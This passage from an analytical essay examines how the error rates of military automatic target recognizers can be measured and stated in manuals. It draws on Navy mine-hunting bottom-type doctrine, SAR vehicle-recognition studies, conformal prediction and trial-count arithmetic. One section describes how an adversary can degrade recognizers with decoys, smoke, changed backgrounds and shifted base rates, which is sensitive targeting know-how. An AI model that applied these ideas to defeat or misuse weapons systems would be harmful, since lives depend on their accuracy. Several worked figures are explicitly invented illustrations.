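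This is a small sample of unclassified American texts about two weapons, and the classified manuals may well contain error rates. But it is hard to find a standard place in these texts to state that a recognizer is wrong one time in ten near farms, whereas mine hunters have had a place for such statements for decades.

### How mine hunters use the seabed

A mine hunter tows or carries a sonar over an area in parallel tracks. The chance of finding a mine depends heavily on the seabed. A mine on smooth sand stands out, a mine among boulders may not, and a mine that has sunk into soft mud may be invisible to the sonar.

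The National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000) sets out how the U.S. Navy dealt with this in a planning publication called NWP 3-15.41. Planners sorted the seabed into doctrinal bottom types, which are fixed categories laid down in official doctrine. They did so in these steps:

1. They classed the sediment as mud, sand or rock.
2. They classed the surface as smooth, moderate or rough, with ridges and other features higher than half a meter counting as rough.
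3. They estimated how deeply a mine would bury itself when it hit the bottom.
4. They combined these findings into a letter from A, the best seabed for mine hunting, to D, where mines are likely to be buried.
5. They added a digit for clutter, meaning objects that look like mines and are not. Up to 14 such objects per square nautical mile gave a 1, from 15 to 40 gave a 2, and more than 40 gave a 3.

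The result was a code between A1 and D3. For each code, the planner looked up a search width and a detection probability. The search width is the width of the strip in which the sonar can be expected to detect mines as it passes, and the detection probability is the chance that it will detect a mine in that strip. The planner used both to work out how many tracks to sail and how far apart they should be.

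Gazagnaire, Beaujean and Stack (2007), in *Combining Model-Based and In Situ Performance Prediction to Evaluate Detection & Classification*, define other quantities a planner needs. A sonar, or the software that processes its images, must both detect an object and classify it as mine-like, so they multiply the probabilities of detection and classification. They define a false alarm as a non-mine labeled "mine-like". Percentage clearance is the number of mines found divided by the number originally there. They also describe a system that uses one Navy sonar's own data to determine the doctrinal bottom type, which indicates how well that sonar should perform against a particular mine.

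A sonar's detection rate is a conditional probability, meaning it holds only under stated conditions. A planner can act on a claim that a sonar finds 80 percent of mines of a given kind on one type of bottom and 60 percent on another, but the 80 percent figure is not much use without those conditions.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is illustrative. A channel is 1,000 yards wide and 10 nautical miles long, an area of about five square nautical miles. The seabed is type B2, for which the planner finds a search width of 200 yards and a combined probability of detection and classification of 0.8.

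Five tracks, 200 yards apart, cover the channel once, and on average the sonar finds 80 percent of the mines. A second pass should find 80 percent of the remaining fifth, bringing the clearance to 96 percent. If *p* is the probability of finding a mine on one pass and *n* is the number of passes, the expected clearance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The formula assumes that a miss on one pass does not make a miss on the next more likely.

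Suppose now that the seabed is type C3, with a search width of 100 yards and a probability of 0.6.

| Passes over each spot | B2: tracks | B2: clearance | C3: tracks | C3: clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 10 | 60% |
| 2 | 10 | 96% | 20 | 84% |
| 3 | 15 | 99.2% | 30 | 93.6% |
| 4 | 20 | 99.8% | 40 | 97.4% |

If the commander wants at least 95 percent clearance, the crew sails 10 tracks over the first seabed and 40 over the second. Here the crew can act on the error rate, because more passes are a known remedy for a less reliable sonar and the planner can calculate how many are needed.

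The clutter digit affects the workload. With 30 mine-like objects per square nautical mile, the B2 channel contains about 150. Gazagnaire and colleagues use a false-alarm rate of 0.1 as their starting value for generic sonars, and at that rate the first pass produces about 15 false contacts. Divers or cameras must check each one. If the second pass makes its errors independently, the number of objects mislabeled at least once rises to about 28. On the C3 seabed, with 60 objects per square nautical mile and four passes, that number would be about 100. Making a second pass helps the crew find more mines but also produces more false alarms, at least when the crew investigates every object flagged on any pass.

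Percentage clearance is an average over the whole channel and does not guarantee that every mine has been found. If the channel held 10 mines and each had a 96 percent chance of being found, the chance that at least one remains is about one in three. The figure also does not indicate whether a particular contact is a mine.

### Why the scheme works, and where it strains

The scheme needs only a few categories, 12 if every letter can be paired with every digit. They fit in a table, and testers can hope to collect enough trials in each. Choosing a category is also practical, because the seabed can be surveyed in advance. According to the National Research Council, the Naval Oceanographic Office surveyed shipping routes in peacetime so that mine hunters could later look mainly for changes. Mines usually stay where they are, so the hunters have time for another pass. A drone crew looking at a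 column of vehicles is much less likely to get a second or third look under the same conditions, and an advance survey cannot show how many tractors will be on the road that morning.

Repeated passes find fewer mines than the formula predicts, because misses often share a cause. If one mine in ten in the B2 channel lies completely under the mud, where the sonar never finds it, an overall rate of 80 percent means that the sonar finds about 89 percent of the exposed mines on each pass. Two passes then give a clearance of about 89 percent of all the mines instead of 96 percent, and no number of passes can raise it above 90 percent. In 2000, trained marine mammals were the American fleet's only means of detecting buried mines. The same reasoning applies to a recognizer that processes ten successive video frames of the same tractor. If the tractor's shape causes the mistake, the later frames add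 very little information.

The width a sonar can search also depends heavily on properties of the seawater that vary from place to place. The Navy's categories accounted for the bottom, but its publication did not adjust the width for the water, even though its oceanographers had detailed data on it. If the real width in the B2 channel is 150 yards instead of 200, five tracks leave a quarter of the bottom unsearched, and a single pass clears 60 percent of the mines instead of 80. Mine hunters call these unsearched gaps "holidays". If the real width is greater than the planner assumed, the ships waste time searching the same ground twice.

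Planners may also lack the data to choose the right category, because measuring roughness and clutter takes high-resolution surveys that do not exist for many remote areas. An enemy can deliberately make the hunt harder by laying a few real mines on a rough bottom already full of mine-like objects, or by adding decoys as cheap as empty barrels, each of which the hunters have to investigate. Newer mines with unusual shapes or sound-absorbing coatings may not match the mines on which the table's figures are based.

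Software that reads sonar pictures depends on details of the seabed that the doctrinal types describe only roughly. A mine appears as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it. Gazagnaire and colleagues explain that background pixels on flat, smooth sand seldom resemble either one. Rippled sand produces many very bright and very dark pixels, which makes the mine harder for the software to separate from the bottom. Their method uses the picture itself to estimate how closely the background resembles the echo and shadow, in windows about 1.7 meters across. They still assigned roughness mainly by the Navy's planning publication because, they wrote, it was doctrine. More accurate techniques were under investigation.

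They regard advance estimates of detection and false alarms as "inevitably inaccurate" because planners cannot forecast currents, ripples and clutter well enough. They propose planning with a model, then replacing its estimates with measurements once the sonar is in the water. The crew can then add passes where conditions are worse than planned and save time where they are better. They give thin evidence for their own tool, reporting informal validation on several sonars, although a Navy division had chosen it as its trusted model for defining what its systems could do.

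Gazagnaire and colleagues summarize a more direct approach to automatic recognition, in which a NATO research center inserted simulated mines into real sonar images of the local seabed and counted how many the recognizer found. The center sorted the seabed by texture into flat sand, sand ripples and a "complex" group that included rocks, seaweed and sea grass, and calculated detection and false-alarm rates for each. This method tests the recognizer against the clutter it will meet, and a crew could repeat the test after the recognizer is retrained. However, the results depend on how well the simulated mines match the real ones. If the enemy has laid a type that nobody simulated, the test won't have measured how often the recognizer detects it.

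## What does a limit of a learned recognizer look like?

Developers train a learned recognizer on one sample of labeled pictures, and testers measure its error rates on another. The measured rates hold for conditions like those in the samples. The boundary of those conditions is the recognizer's validity limit, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is.

### Where the error rates come from

Developers usually test a recognizer by holding back some of the collected pictures from training and counting its mistakes on them. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from U.S. Navy and Air Force laboratories, points out that the held-back pictures are statistically identical to the training pictures. A good score therefore shows that the recognizer has done more than memorize individual pictures, but not how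 it will perform in another place or season, or with another sensor.

In 1996, long before today's neural networks, Keydel, Lee and Moore wrote in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that recognizers built on measured examples are confined to the scenarios in their reference data. In 2023, the U.S. Navy sought better mine-recognition software for coastal waters, where marine life causes false alarms. When a bidder asked whether the sensors would change, the Navy replied in *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* that they probably would, but that there was "no expectation for the algorithm to perform against datasets it was not trained on".

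Testers summarize the errors with two rates. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the recognizer labels as targets, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it labels as targets. Neither rate means much alone, because most recognizers score each object and label it a target when the score passes a threshold, and lowering the threshold raises both rates. Daniell (2015), in *Sonar Image Interpretation for Sub-Sea Operations*, therefore compared two mine recognizers at the same detection rate, 85 percent, and the newer one's false-alarm rate was 80 percent lower.

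A confusion table gives the counts behind these rates, with a row for each true class and a column for each label. When there are many vehicle types, the table also shows which ones the recognizer mixes up, such as tractors with armored vehicles.

Many recognizers attach a confidence score to each label. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the labels are right, so about 90 percent of labels with a score of 90 percent are correct. Calibration, like the error rates, may not hold under distribution shift, meaning any difference between the data used to build and test the recognizer and the data it receives in use. Known vehicles may look different, new kinds of vehicle may appear, or the proportions of the classes may change.

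### What a "target" label is worth

The recognizer in this example is invented. In clear air its detection rate is 95 percent and its false-alarm rate 2 percent. In dust they are 80 and 10 percent. A drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are targets, so the base rate is 10 percent. In clear air the confusion table looks like this:

| | Labeled "target" | Not labeled "target" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
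| Real targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The recognizer applies the label "target" 113 times and is right 95 times, or 84 percent. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the share of "target" labels that are right is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The next table applies the formula to dusty conditions and to an area with only 10 targets. Fractional vehicle counts are averages over many such flights.

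| Air | Targets among 1,000 vehicles | Targets labeled "target" | Other vehicles labeled "target" | "Target" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| Dust | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Clear | 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Dust | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

In clear air, the share of target labels that are correct falls from 84 to 32 percent, even though the recognizer and the weather are the same. Only the base rate has changed, with fewer targets to find and slightly more other vehicles to mislabel.

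Overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the recognizer sorts correctly, does not show this. It rises slightly, from 97.7 to 98.0 percent, because the recognizer is good at leaving ordinary vehicles unlabeled and there are now more of them. Software that never applied the label "target" would score 99 percent in the second area.

Confidence scores do not solve the problem either. Suppose developers calibrated the recognizer in clear air where 100 of every 1,000 vehicles were targets, and it shows 84 percent confidence beside every "target" label. Over the area with 10 targets per 1,000 vehicles, it would still show 84 percent, but only 32 percent of those labels would be right.

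Testers can measure *d* and *f* on a range, but *b* depends on where the enemy is that day. The example also uses one false-alarm rate for all non-targets, though in a district full of tractors the rate could be well above 2 percent even in clear air.

### Four kinds of limit

For a crew, an important difference between these limits is whether anyone can tell that the recognizer has passed one. They fall into four kinds:

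- conditions the crew can observe, such as dust or the angle from which the sensor looks down
- conditions the crew cannot observe, such as the base rate, or the recognizer's reliance on the ground around a vehicle
- conditions an adversary can change, for example with decoys, camouflage or jamming
- failures nobody has tested for, such as the label that the recognizer gives to a vehicle type missing from both the training and the test pictures

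The same physical cause can belong to more than one kind of limit. Natural dust is an observable condition, but an enemy who sees that the recognizer fails in dust can make smoke. Testing can also move a failure out of the last kind, although the crew may still be unable to observe it.

### Radar tests under changed conditions

Much of the public evidence on vehicle recognition concerns synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground day or night in any weather. In the 1990s, American defense researchers released the best-known test data, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which consists of radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle.

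In the standard MSTAR test, the training pictures were taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal (its depression angle), and the test pictures at 15 degrees. The program's researchers also defined "extended operating conditions". *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), which uses the same data, describes one that tests different versions of the same vehicle. In *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997) wanted evaluators to consider explicitly how the test data relate to the training data. Many later researchers nevertheless concentrated on the standard test, where neural networks now score about 99 percent.

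In *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built a harder test. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene and compared ten recognition methods. In each setting, they changed one condition between training and testing. The table gives the best result in each setting alongside that of SARATR-X, a network pretrained on radar images, which did best when training and testing conditions were alike.

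| Change between training and test | Best of ten methods | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarization (orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle: from 15 degrees to 30, 45 and 60 | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Scene: from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | 19.5% |
| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 29.0% | 26.4% |

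SARATR-X's score fell by about 7 points in a new radar band and by 77 in a new scene. Its standard score did not indicate that difference. The method that did best in new scenes scored only 89.1 percent on the standard test, so a buyer who chose by that score would have rejected it.

These figures are accuracies for pictures that always contain one of the 40 known types, not detection or false-alarm rates. The 96.4 percent is probably inflated, because the standard setting splits the pictures between training and test at random, and pictures of the same vehicle from neighboring directions are nearly identical.

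*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint with public code, makes this point about near-duplicates and uses the same pictures to study the depression angle more closely. The aircraft's instruments record that angle, so the crew can know it. Shaya trained every network on 230 pictures of each vehicle type and varied only the angles. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent at that angle. Average accuracy was 57 percent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees, and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Mixing more angles into the same number of pictures did not help.

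The averages would still make a poor rule for crews, because accuracy at a gap of 15 degrees ranged from 37 to 73 percent depending on the angles, and the steepest view was the hardest to reach. Shaya proposes that the software calculate the gap for each candidate vehicle type and refer the picture to an analyst when the gap is large. The system already has the information needed to do this, though someone would have to decide what counts as large.

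Some observable conditions, such as the model of sonar, matter less than one might expect. When Daniell trained the newer mine recognizer on data from another model of sonar, its detection rate was only 6 percent lower. In a separate experiment, Daniell filtered another recognizer's results according to the local sea floor, which cut its false-alarm rate by 70 percent while keeping its detection rate at 85 percent. Like the mine hunters' tables, this filter uses a condition that someone can measure on the spot.

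### The ground behind the vehicle

A crew can see that a truck is in a factory yard, but not whether the recognizer has been relying on the ground around it. This reliance has long been a problem with MSTAR. According to Shaya's summary of earlier work, Belloni and colleagues found that removing the background from the pictures cut a trained recognizer's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent. When Geng and colleagues replaced the background with other ground, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent.

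Shaya blanked out the middle of each MSTAR picture, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on the frames. It identified the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 99.1 percent for whole pictures and 10 percent for guessing. On the newer Chinese pictures, with training and test pictures from the same mix of scenes, a network given pictures without the vehicle scored 63.3 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. Why the ground reveals the vehicle is unclear, because the MSTAR collection details that might explain it are not public.

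These results show that the ground contains clues to the vehicle type. They do not prove that a network trained on whole pictures uses them. A change of scene gives better evidence. Shaya trained networks on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them in cities, factories and woodland:

| What the network saw | Held-back pictures from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
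| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, a network shown pictures with the ground removed did better than one shown whole pictures, so the ground was misleading the second network. However, removing the ground recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Part of the remaining loss may come from buildings and trees, which can hide a vehicle from the radar or add echoes. The "vehicle only" pictures also contained some ground, because the square Shaya used was larger than most of the vehicles.

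Pretraining on radar pictures did not remove the shortcut. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than a network pretrained on photographs, although the two scored about the same on whole pictures under standard conditions. A manual writer could not tell from the standard scores alone which recognizer depended more on the background.

### What an adversary can change

Public test results are scarcest for electronic jamming and adversarial perturbations (small changes designed to make a recognizer fail). *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the things a robust system should withstand, but how well fielded recognizers withstand them is mostly not public.

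The scene tests give some idea of the danger, because an enemy can change the background by parking somewhere else. A commander who moves his vehicles from open ground into a factory yard creates roughly the change that reduced the best method in Liu and colleagues' comparison to 33.6 percent, even if he knows nothing about the software.

He can also change the base rate. In the invented example, replacing 90 of the 100 targets with ordinary traffic cuts the chance that a clear-air "target" label is correct from 84 to 32 percent. If the crew counts decoys as non-targets, decoys that fool the recognizer instead raise the false-alarm rate, and a rate measured without decoys no longer applies.

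An error rate measured on a range holds only until the enemy reacts to it. If a recognizer performs badly in smoke, the enemy may use more smoke, whereas the amount of dust does not depend on how well the recognizer handles it.

### Missing vehicle types and new model versions

Nobody can give an error rate for a failure that nobody has tested for, but experiments can show what such failures would look like by creating a gap on purpose. Shaya did this with a partial library, a set of training pictures that covered 30 of the 40 vehicle types at the test angle. The network's training pictures of the other ten were all from another angle.

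Including pictures of the other 30 types at the test angle made recognition of the missing types worse. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the missing types was 22.4 percent when no type had pictures at the test angle, and 9.0 percent when the other 30 did. The network labeled 89.5 percent of the pictures of missing types as one of those 30. It had apparently learned that a picture from the test angle must show one of the types it had pictures of at that angle. With a gap of 15 degrees, accuracy fell only from 71.0 to 68.6 percent.

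At the 45-degree gap, the network scored 68.6 percent on the 30 covered types, so a crew that met mostly those types would have little reason to suspect the gap. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident identifications, but the study reports only the labels, not their confidence scores. A warning based on low confidence might have caught some of the wrong answers.

Retraining can also create untested failures. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks on simulated radar images with added noise, varying only the random numbers used to start training. On real MSTAR images from similar angles, the networks scored between 69.9 and 86.5 percent. On real images from a much steeper angle, about 30 degrees, they scored between 10.5 and 95.6 percent.

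The standard test did not reliably predict which networks would stay accurate at the steeper angle. Two of them had nearly the same accuracy on the pictures that the researchers used for tuning, 81 and 82 percent, but at the steep angle the first scored 67.5 percent and the second 44.7 percent. The steep-angle set had only 114 pictures of two vehicle types, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the choice of pictures is unlikely to explain a range of 85 points across the networks. If developers retrain a recognizer and repeat only the standard test, they may not notice that the new version no longer works at steep angles.

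### Flagging unfamiliar pictures

If nobody can list every condition in advance, the software might at least flag pictures that differ from its training data. Rainey and colleagues tested one such method. The network turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The method measures the distance from a new picture's point to the nearest point in a reference set of familiar pictures, and flags the new picture if that distance exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the method would flag about 1 percent of familiar pictures.

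The method flagged every photograph of household-sized objects and every picture of random noise. It was much less useful for radar pictures of vehicles. The table gives results for two of the networks, A and D. The simulated pictures are the clean originals of the noisy ones used in training.

| Test pictures | Network | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean simulated pictures | A | 66.2% | 98.4% |
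| Real pictures, similar angle | A | 30.2% | 69.0% |
| Real pictures, steep angle | A | 87.7% | 26.3% |
| Clean simulated pictures | D | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Real pictures, similar angle | D | 32.1% | 87.2% |
| Real pictures, steep angle | D | 95.6% | 80.7% |

A crew that discarded every flagged label from network A would have thrown away 891 labels for the clean simulated pictures, 98 percent of them correct. It would also have missed more than half of the 417 mistakes network A made on the real pictures from similar angles, because those pictures had no flag.

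The flag gave some information about accuracy on those pictures, since network A was right on 76 percent of the unflagged ones and 52 percent of the flagged ones. But at the steep angle, network D had both the largest share of flags and the highest accuracy of the four networks examined closely. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their method is not a good proxy for whether a recognizer can do its task. Some unfamiliar pictures may be easier to classify than familiar-looking ones.

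The results also depend on the network and the scoring method. *Open Horizons* (2025) tested four scoring methods with three networks on general images. When each combination was set to reject 95 percent of images from unknown classes, the best also rejected about 38 percent of images from known classes, and the worst about 95 percent. Methods made for target recognition may do better. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reports a method that beat others on two datasets at rejecting unknown classes and at assessing the reliability of its own labels. Such methods may still perform worse in a new scene.

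### Sets of labels with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction offers something closer to a guarantee. Instead of one label, the software gives a set of labels, and the developer decides in advance how often the set may omit the right one. As Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain, it can be added to any method of prediction. A common version works in four steps, shown here with invented numbers:

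1. The developer chooses an error rate of 10 percent and sets aside 1,000 labeled pictures that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
2. The recognizer assigns a probability to every possible label for each picture, and the developer notes the probability of the true one.
3. The developer finds the cutoff that about 900 of the 1,000 true labels reach. Suppose it is 30 percent.
4. For each new picture, the software gives every label whose probability is at least 30 percent.

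If a picture gets 95 percent for "tank", the set contains only that label. If it gets 55 percent for "tank" and 35 percent for "tractor", the set contains both, so the crew can see that the doubt is between those two. If no label reaches 30 percent, the set is empty.

About 90 percent of the sets will contain the right label, even if the recognizer is poor, because a poor recognizer produces larger sets. This requires the new pictures to come from the same distribution as the calibration pictures.

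Even then, the 90 percent is an average over all pictures. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it may not hold for a particular subgroup. If 10 of 1,000 vehicles are targets, the method may omit the right label for about 100 vehicles, and those could include all 10 targets. The guarantee also does not cover how often a set containing only "tank" is right, which is probably what a crew about to fire wants to know.

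The guarantee fails when the pictures differ from those used for calibration. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) calibrated on clean photographs and tested on altered ones. After a moderate change in brightness, 84.1 percent of the sets contained the right label. After a severe change in contrast, only 5.3 percent did, and 75.7 percent of the sets were empty. An empty set is visibly a failure, but only about one in five of the non-empty sets contained the right label, and nothing marked the rest as wrong.

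Some newer versions allow for a shift whose size the developer chooses beforehand. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), these versions kept the right label in the set more often than the ordinary version, which failed at every level of image damage, but they also got worse as the damage increased. The developer has to guess how bad the dust will be, and allowing for a larger shift makes the sets larger, so a cautious guess gives the crew longer lists of possible vehicles even on clear days.

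A change in the base rate can also break the guarantee, even if every vehicle looks the same as it did in testing. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed this by resampling the test pictures so that the classes appeared in different proportions. It suggests recalibrating with representative data from the new setting. A hospital can collect labeled scans, but a drone unit would need labeled pictures of enemy vehicles from the area it is about to enter.

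Good results before deployment are also weak evidence that the guarantee will hold later. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used tables of data from around the COVID-19 pandemic, not pictures, and aimed for 90 percent of the sets to contain the right answer. In validation, between 83.6 and 99.9 percent did, depending on the task. On later data, between 12 and 100 percent did.

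*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) notes that existing conformal methods assume a finite, known list of labels. If the list has 40 vehicle types and the enemy fields a forty-first, no prediction set can contain the right label, whatever error rate the developer chose.

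## Can a warning or a table state such a limit?

Suppose a drone crew's manual has to include the fact that dust lowers the invented recognizer's detection rate from 95 to 80 percent and raises its false-alarm rate from 2 to 10 percent. To use that fact well, the crew also needs the base rate, some idea of how uncertain the two rates are, and the model version that testers measured. No form of text used in manuals has an obvious place for all of this information.

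### One limit, written five ways

A wrong label could kill someone, so the writer might begin with a warning.

> WARNING
> The recognizer may misidentify vehicles in dust. Firing on its label alone may kill friendly soldiers or civilians.

This warning follows the drafting rules because it is short and gives both the hazard and the result. But the crew cannot tell from it whether a light haze counts as dust, and it omits everything else on the list.

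The warning "may misidentify vehicles in dust" is true of a recognizer whether its false-alarm rate is 1 percent or 50 percent. Suppose the recognizer detects 80 percent of targets, and one vehicle in ten is a target. About 90 percent of its "target" labels are right at the 1 percent rate, compared with about 15 percent at the 50 percent rate. Developers could reduce the false-alarm rate from 50 percent to 1 percent without having to reword the warning.

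A caution can cover lost mission effectiveness, at least under the diving manual's definition, so the writer can use one to mention missed targets.

> CAUTION
> Dust degrades the recognizer. The crew may miss targets or waste weapons on other vehicles.

The crew now knows about both kinds of error but still has no figures for either. The writer could put those in a note.

> NOTE
> In dust, the recognizer labels 80 percent of targets and 10 percent of other vehicles as targets. In clear air, the figures are 95 percent and 2 percent.

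If one vehicle in ten is a target, 47 percent of "target" labels are right, and if one in a hundred is, 7 percent are. A reader could easily take "10 percent of other vehicles" to mean that nine "target" labels in ten are right.

The drafting rules do not keep figures out of warnings, so a careful writer could do better than the first attempt:

> WARNING
> In dust, model version 4 labeled 10 of 100 non-target vehicles as targets. Where few vehicles are targets, most of its "target" labels will be wrong. Firing on the label alone may kill friendly soldiers or civilians.

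This is a good warning that at least touches on everything the crew needs, but it covers only one condition. The manual would need similar warnings for fog, long range and steep angles. It would also need one for dust at long range, where the errors may be worse than either condition alone would suggest.

A binding limitation is much shorter.

> LIMITATION
> Crews shall not use automatic recognition when dust reduces visibility below 2 kilometers.

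The crew can measure visibility and obey. The error rates are gone, because someone has already used them to choose the 2 kilometers.

The last option is a table.

> Model version 4. Trials in each condition: 100 targets, 100 other vehicles.
>
> | Air | Targets labeled "target" | Other vehicles labeled "target" |
> |---|---|---|
> | Clear | 95 | 2 |
> | Dust | 80 | 10 |

Because the table gives counts, a reader can work out the uncertainty. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report, tabulates confidence limits for such counts. With 10 errors in 100 trials, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the true error rate is below about 16 percent. If the rate is 16 percent and one vehicle in ten is a target, only about 36 percent of "target" labels in dust are right, compared with 47 percent if the rate is 10 percent.

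The table still lacks the base rate, but the writer can add columns for it without new trials, because a formula gives the share of correct labels at each base rate. At a base rate of 30 percent, for example, that share is 77 percent in dust. The crew then has to judge which column applies.

| Form | Condition | Error rates | Base rate | Uncertainty | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Named only | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
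| Caution | Named only | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Note | Named only | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Limitation | Measurable | Lost | Assumed but not stated | Lost | Lost |
| Table | Named, or measurable if the writer defines it | Kept | Kept if the writer adds columns | Kept, as counts | Kept |

### Who chooses the 2 kilometers?

The recognizer's performance probably declines gradually as dust thickens. The rates for intermediate visibility in this table are invented, like the rest of the example.

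| Visibility | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct "target" labels, base rate 10% | Correct "target" labels, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 2% | 84% | 32% |
| 5 km | 91% | 4% | 72% | 19% |
| 3 km | 87% | 6% | 62% | 13% |
| 2 km | 84% | 8% | 54% | 10% |
| 1 km | 80% | 10% | 47% | 7% |

A visibility limit of 2 kilometers allows a crew to use the recognizer at 2.1 kilometers but not at 1.9, although the software makes almost the same errors at both. Speed limits have the same drawback, and people accept it because a fixed number is easy to obey. The harder problem is justifying the choice of 2 kilometers.

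Suppose the responsible authority considers a wrong strike *c* times as bad as a correct strike is good. Acting on the label alone is then worthwhile only if correct "target" labels outnumber wrong ones by more than *c* to one. With detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, that means

*db* / (*f*(1 − *b*)) > *c*, or equivalently *d*/*f* > *c*(1 − *b*)/*b*.

If *c* is 1 and one vehicle in ten is a target, *d*/*f* must exceed 9. The ratio is 10.5 at 2 kilometers and 8 at 1 kilometer, so the limit is between those distances. If the authority considers a wrong strike five times as bad, *d*/*f* must exceed 45, and only clear air, at 47.5, meets that requirement. If one vehicle in a hundred is a target, *d*/*f* must exceed 99 even when *c* is 1, so the crew should never act on the label alone.

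Engineers cannot measure *c*, because it is a judgment about what a bystander's life is worth compared with a destroyed target, and the base rate *b* changes with the mission. A limitation in a binding manual therefore applies one unstated value of each to every flight. For example, a crew over a market town gets the same 2-kilometer limit as a crew over a road full of enemy armor.

### How many trials a full table needs

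A table avoids the need to choose a line, but dust is only one of the conditions a tester might vary. The others include the range, the angle from which the sensor looks down, the side from which it sees the vehicle, the surroundings and the time of day. With three levels of each, a table for one condition has 3 cells, a table for two has 9, and a table for all six has 3⁶ = 729.

Each cell needs enough trials to support a rate. The cheapest case is one in which the recognizer makes no errors at all. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *e*, testers need enough trials that a recognizer with rate *e* would get through them cleanly no more than 5 percent of the time:

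(1 − *e*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*).

For an error rate of 5 percent, this gives −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so testers need 59 trials. Quality Digest, a trade publication, gives the same figure for factory samples. For 1 percent, it gives −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so testers need 299 trials.

| Claim for every cell, at 95% confidence | Clean trials per cell | Trials for 729 cells |
|---|---|---|
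| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 43,011 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 217,971 |

A test range running 100 independent trials a day would take 430 days for the 5 percent table and almost six years for the 1 percent table. These totals cover only one kind of error. A table with both false alarm and missed target rates requires twice as many trials, because false alarms are measured with non-targets and misses with real targets.

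Even a good recognizer would often fail the no-error test. If its true error rate were 2 percent in every cell, below the 5 percent limit, it would have about a 30 percent chance of completing 59 trials without an error, and it would pass in roughly 220 of the 729 cells. If testers accept one error, they need 93 trials to meet the same standard. If the true rate were exactly 5 percent everywhere, about 35 cells would still pass by luck.

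The formula also assumes, as Collins states, that the trials are independent and made under identical conditions. Repeated passes over the same tractor would not count as independent trials.

Public data are far from this scale. Liu and colleagues had to hire vehicles and sites, apply for airspace and allow for the weather to collect their radar images. They covered four angles of view, two radar bands and five scenes, or at most 40 combinations. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* describes a test on the older MSTAR data, at a depression angle of 45 degrees, that covers only three types of target, compared with ten in the standard test.

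### The objection from flight manuals

Pilots already work with conditional data. The runway length an airplane needs for takeoff depends on its weight, the temperature, the airport's altitude, the wind, and the runway's slope and condition. Those are also six conditions, yet no manufacturer flies hundreds of thousands of takeoffs to test every combination. Instead, pilots routinely use charts in the flight manual. If a chart can handle takeoff, perhaps one could also handle a recognizer.

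Charts reduce the number of trials needed because engineers can interpolate, which means estimating a value between two tested points. Suppose an airplane needs 600 meters of runway at 20 degrees Celsius and 660 meters at 30 degrees. At 25 degrees it will need about 630. Warmer air is thinner, so the airplane has to reach a higher speed to lift off and its engines produce less thrust. Both effects grow gradually, and engineers know the equations for them, so they have no reason to expect the airplane to need 900 meters at 25 degrees.

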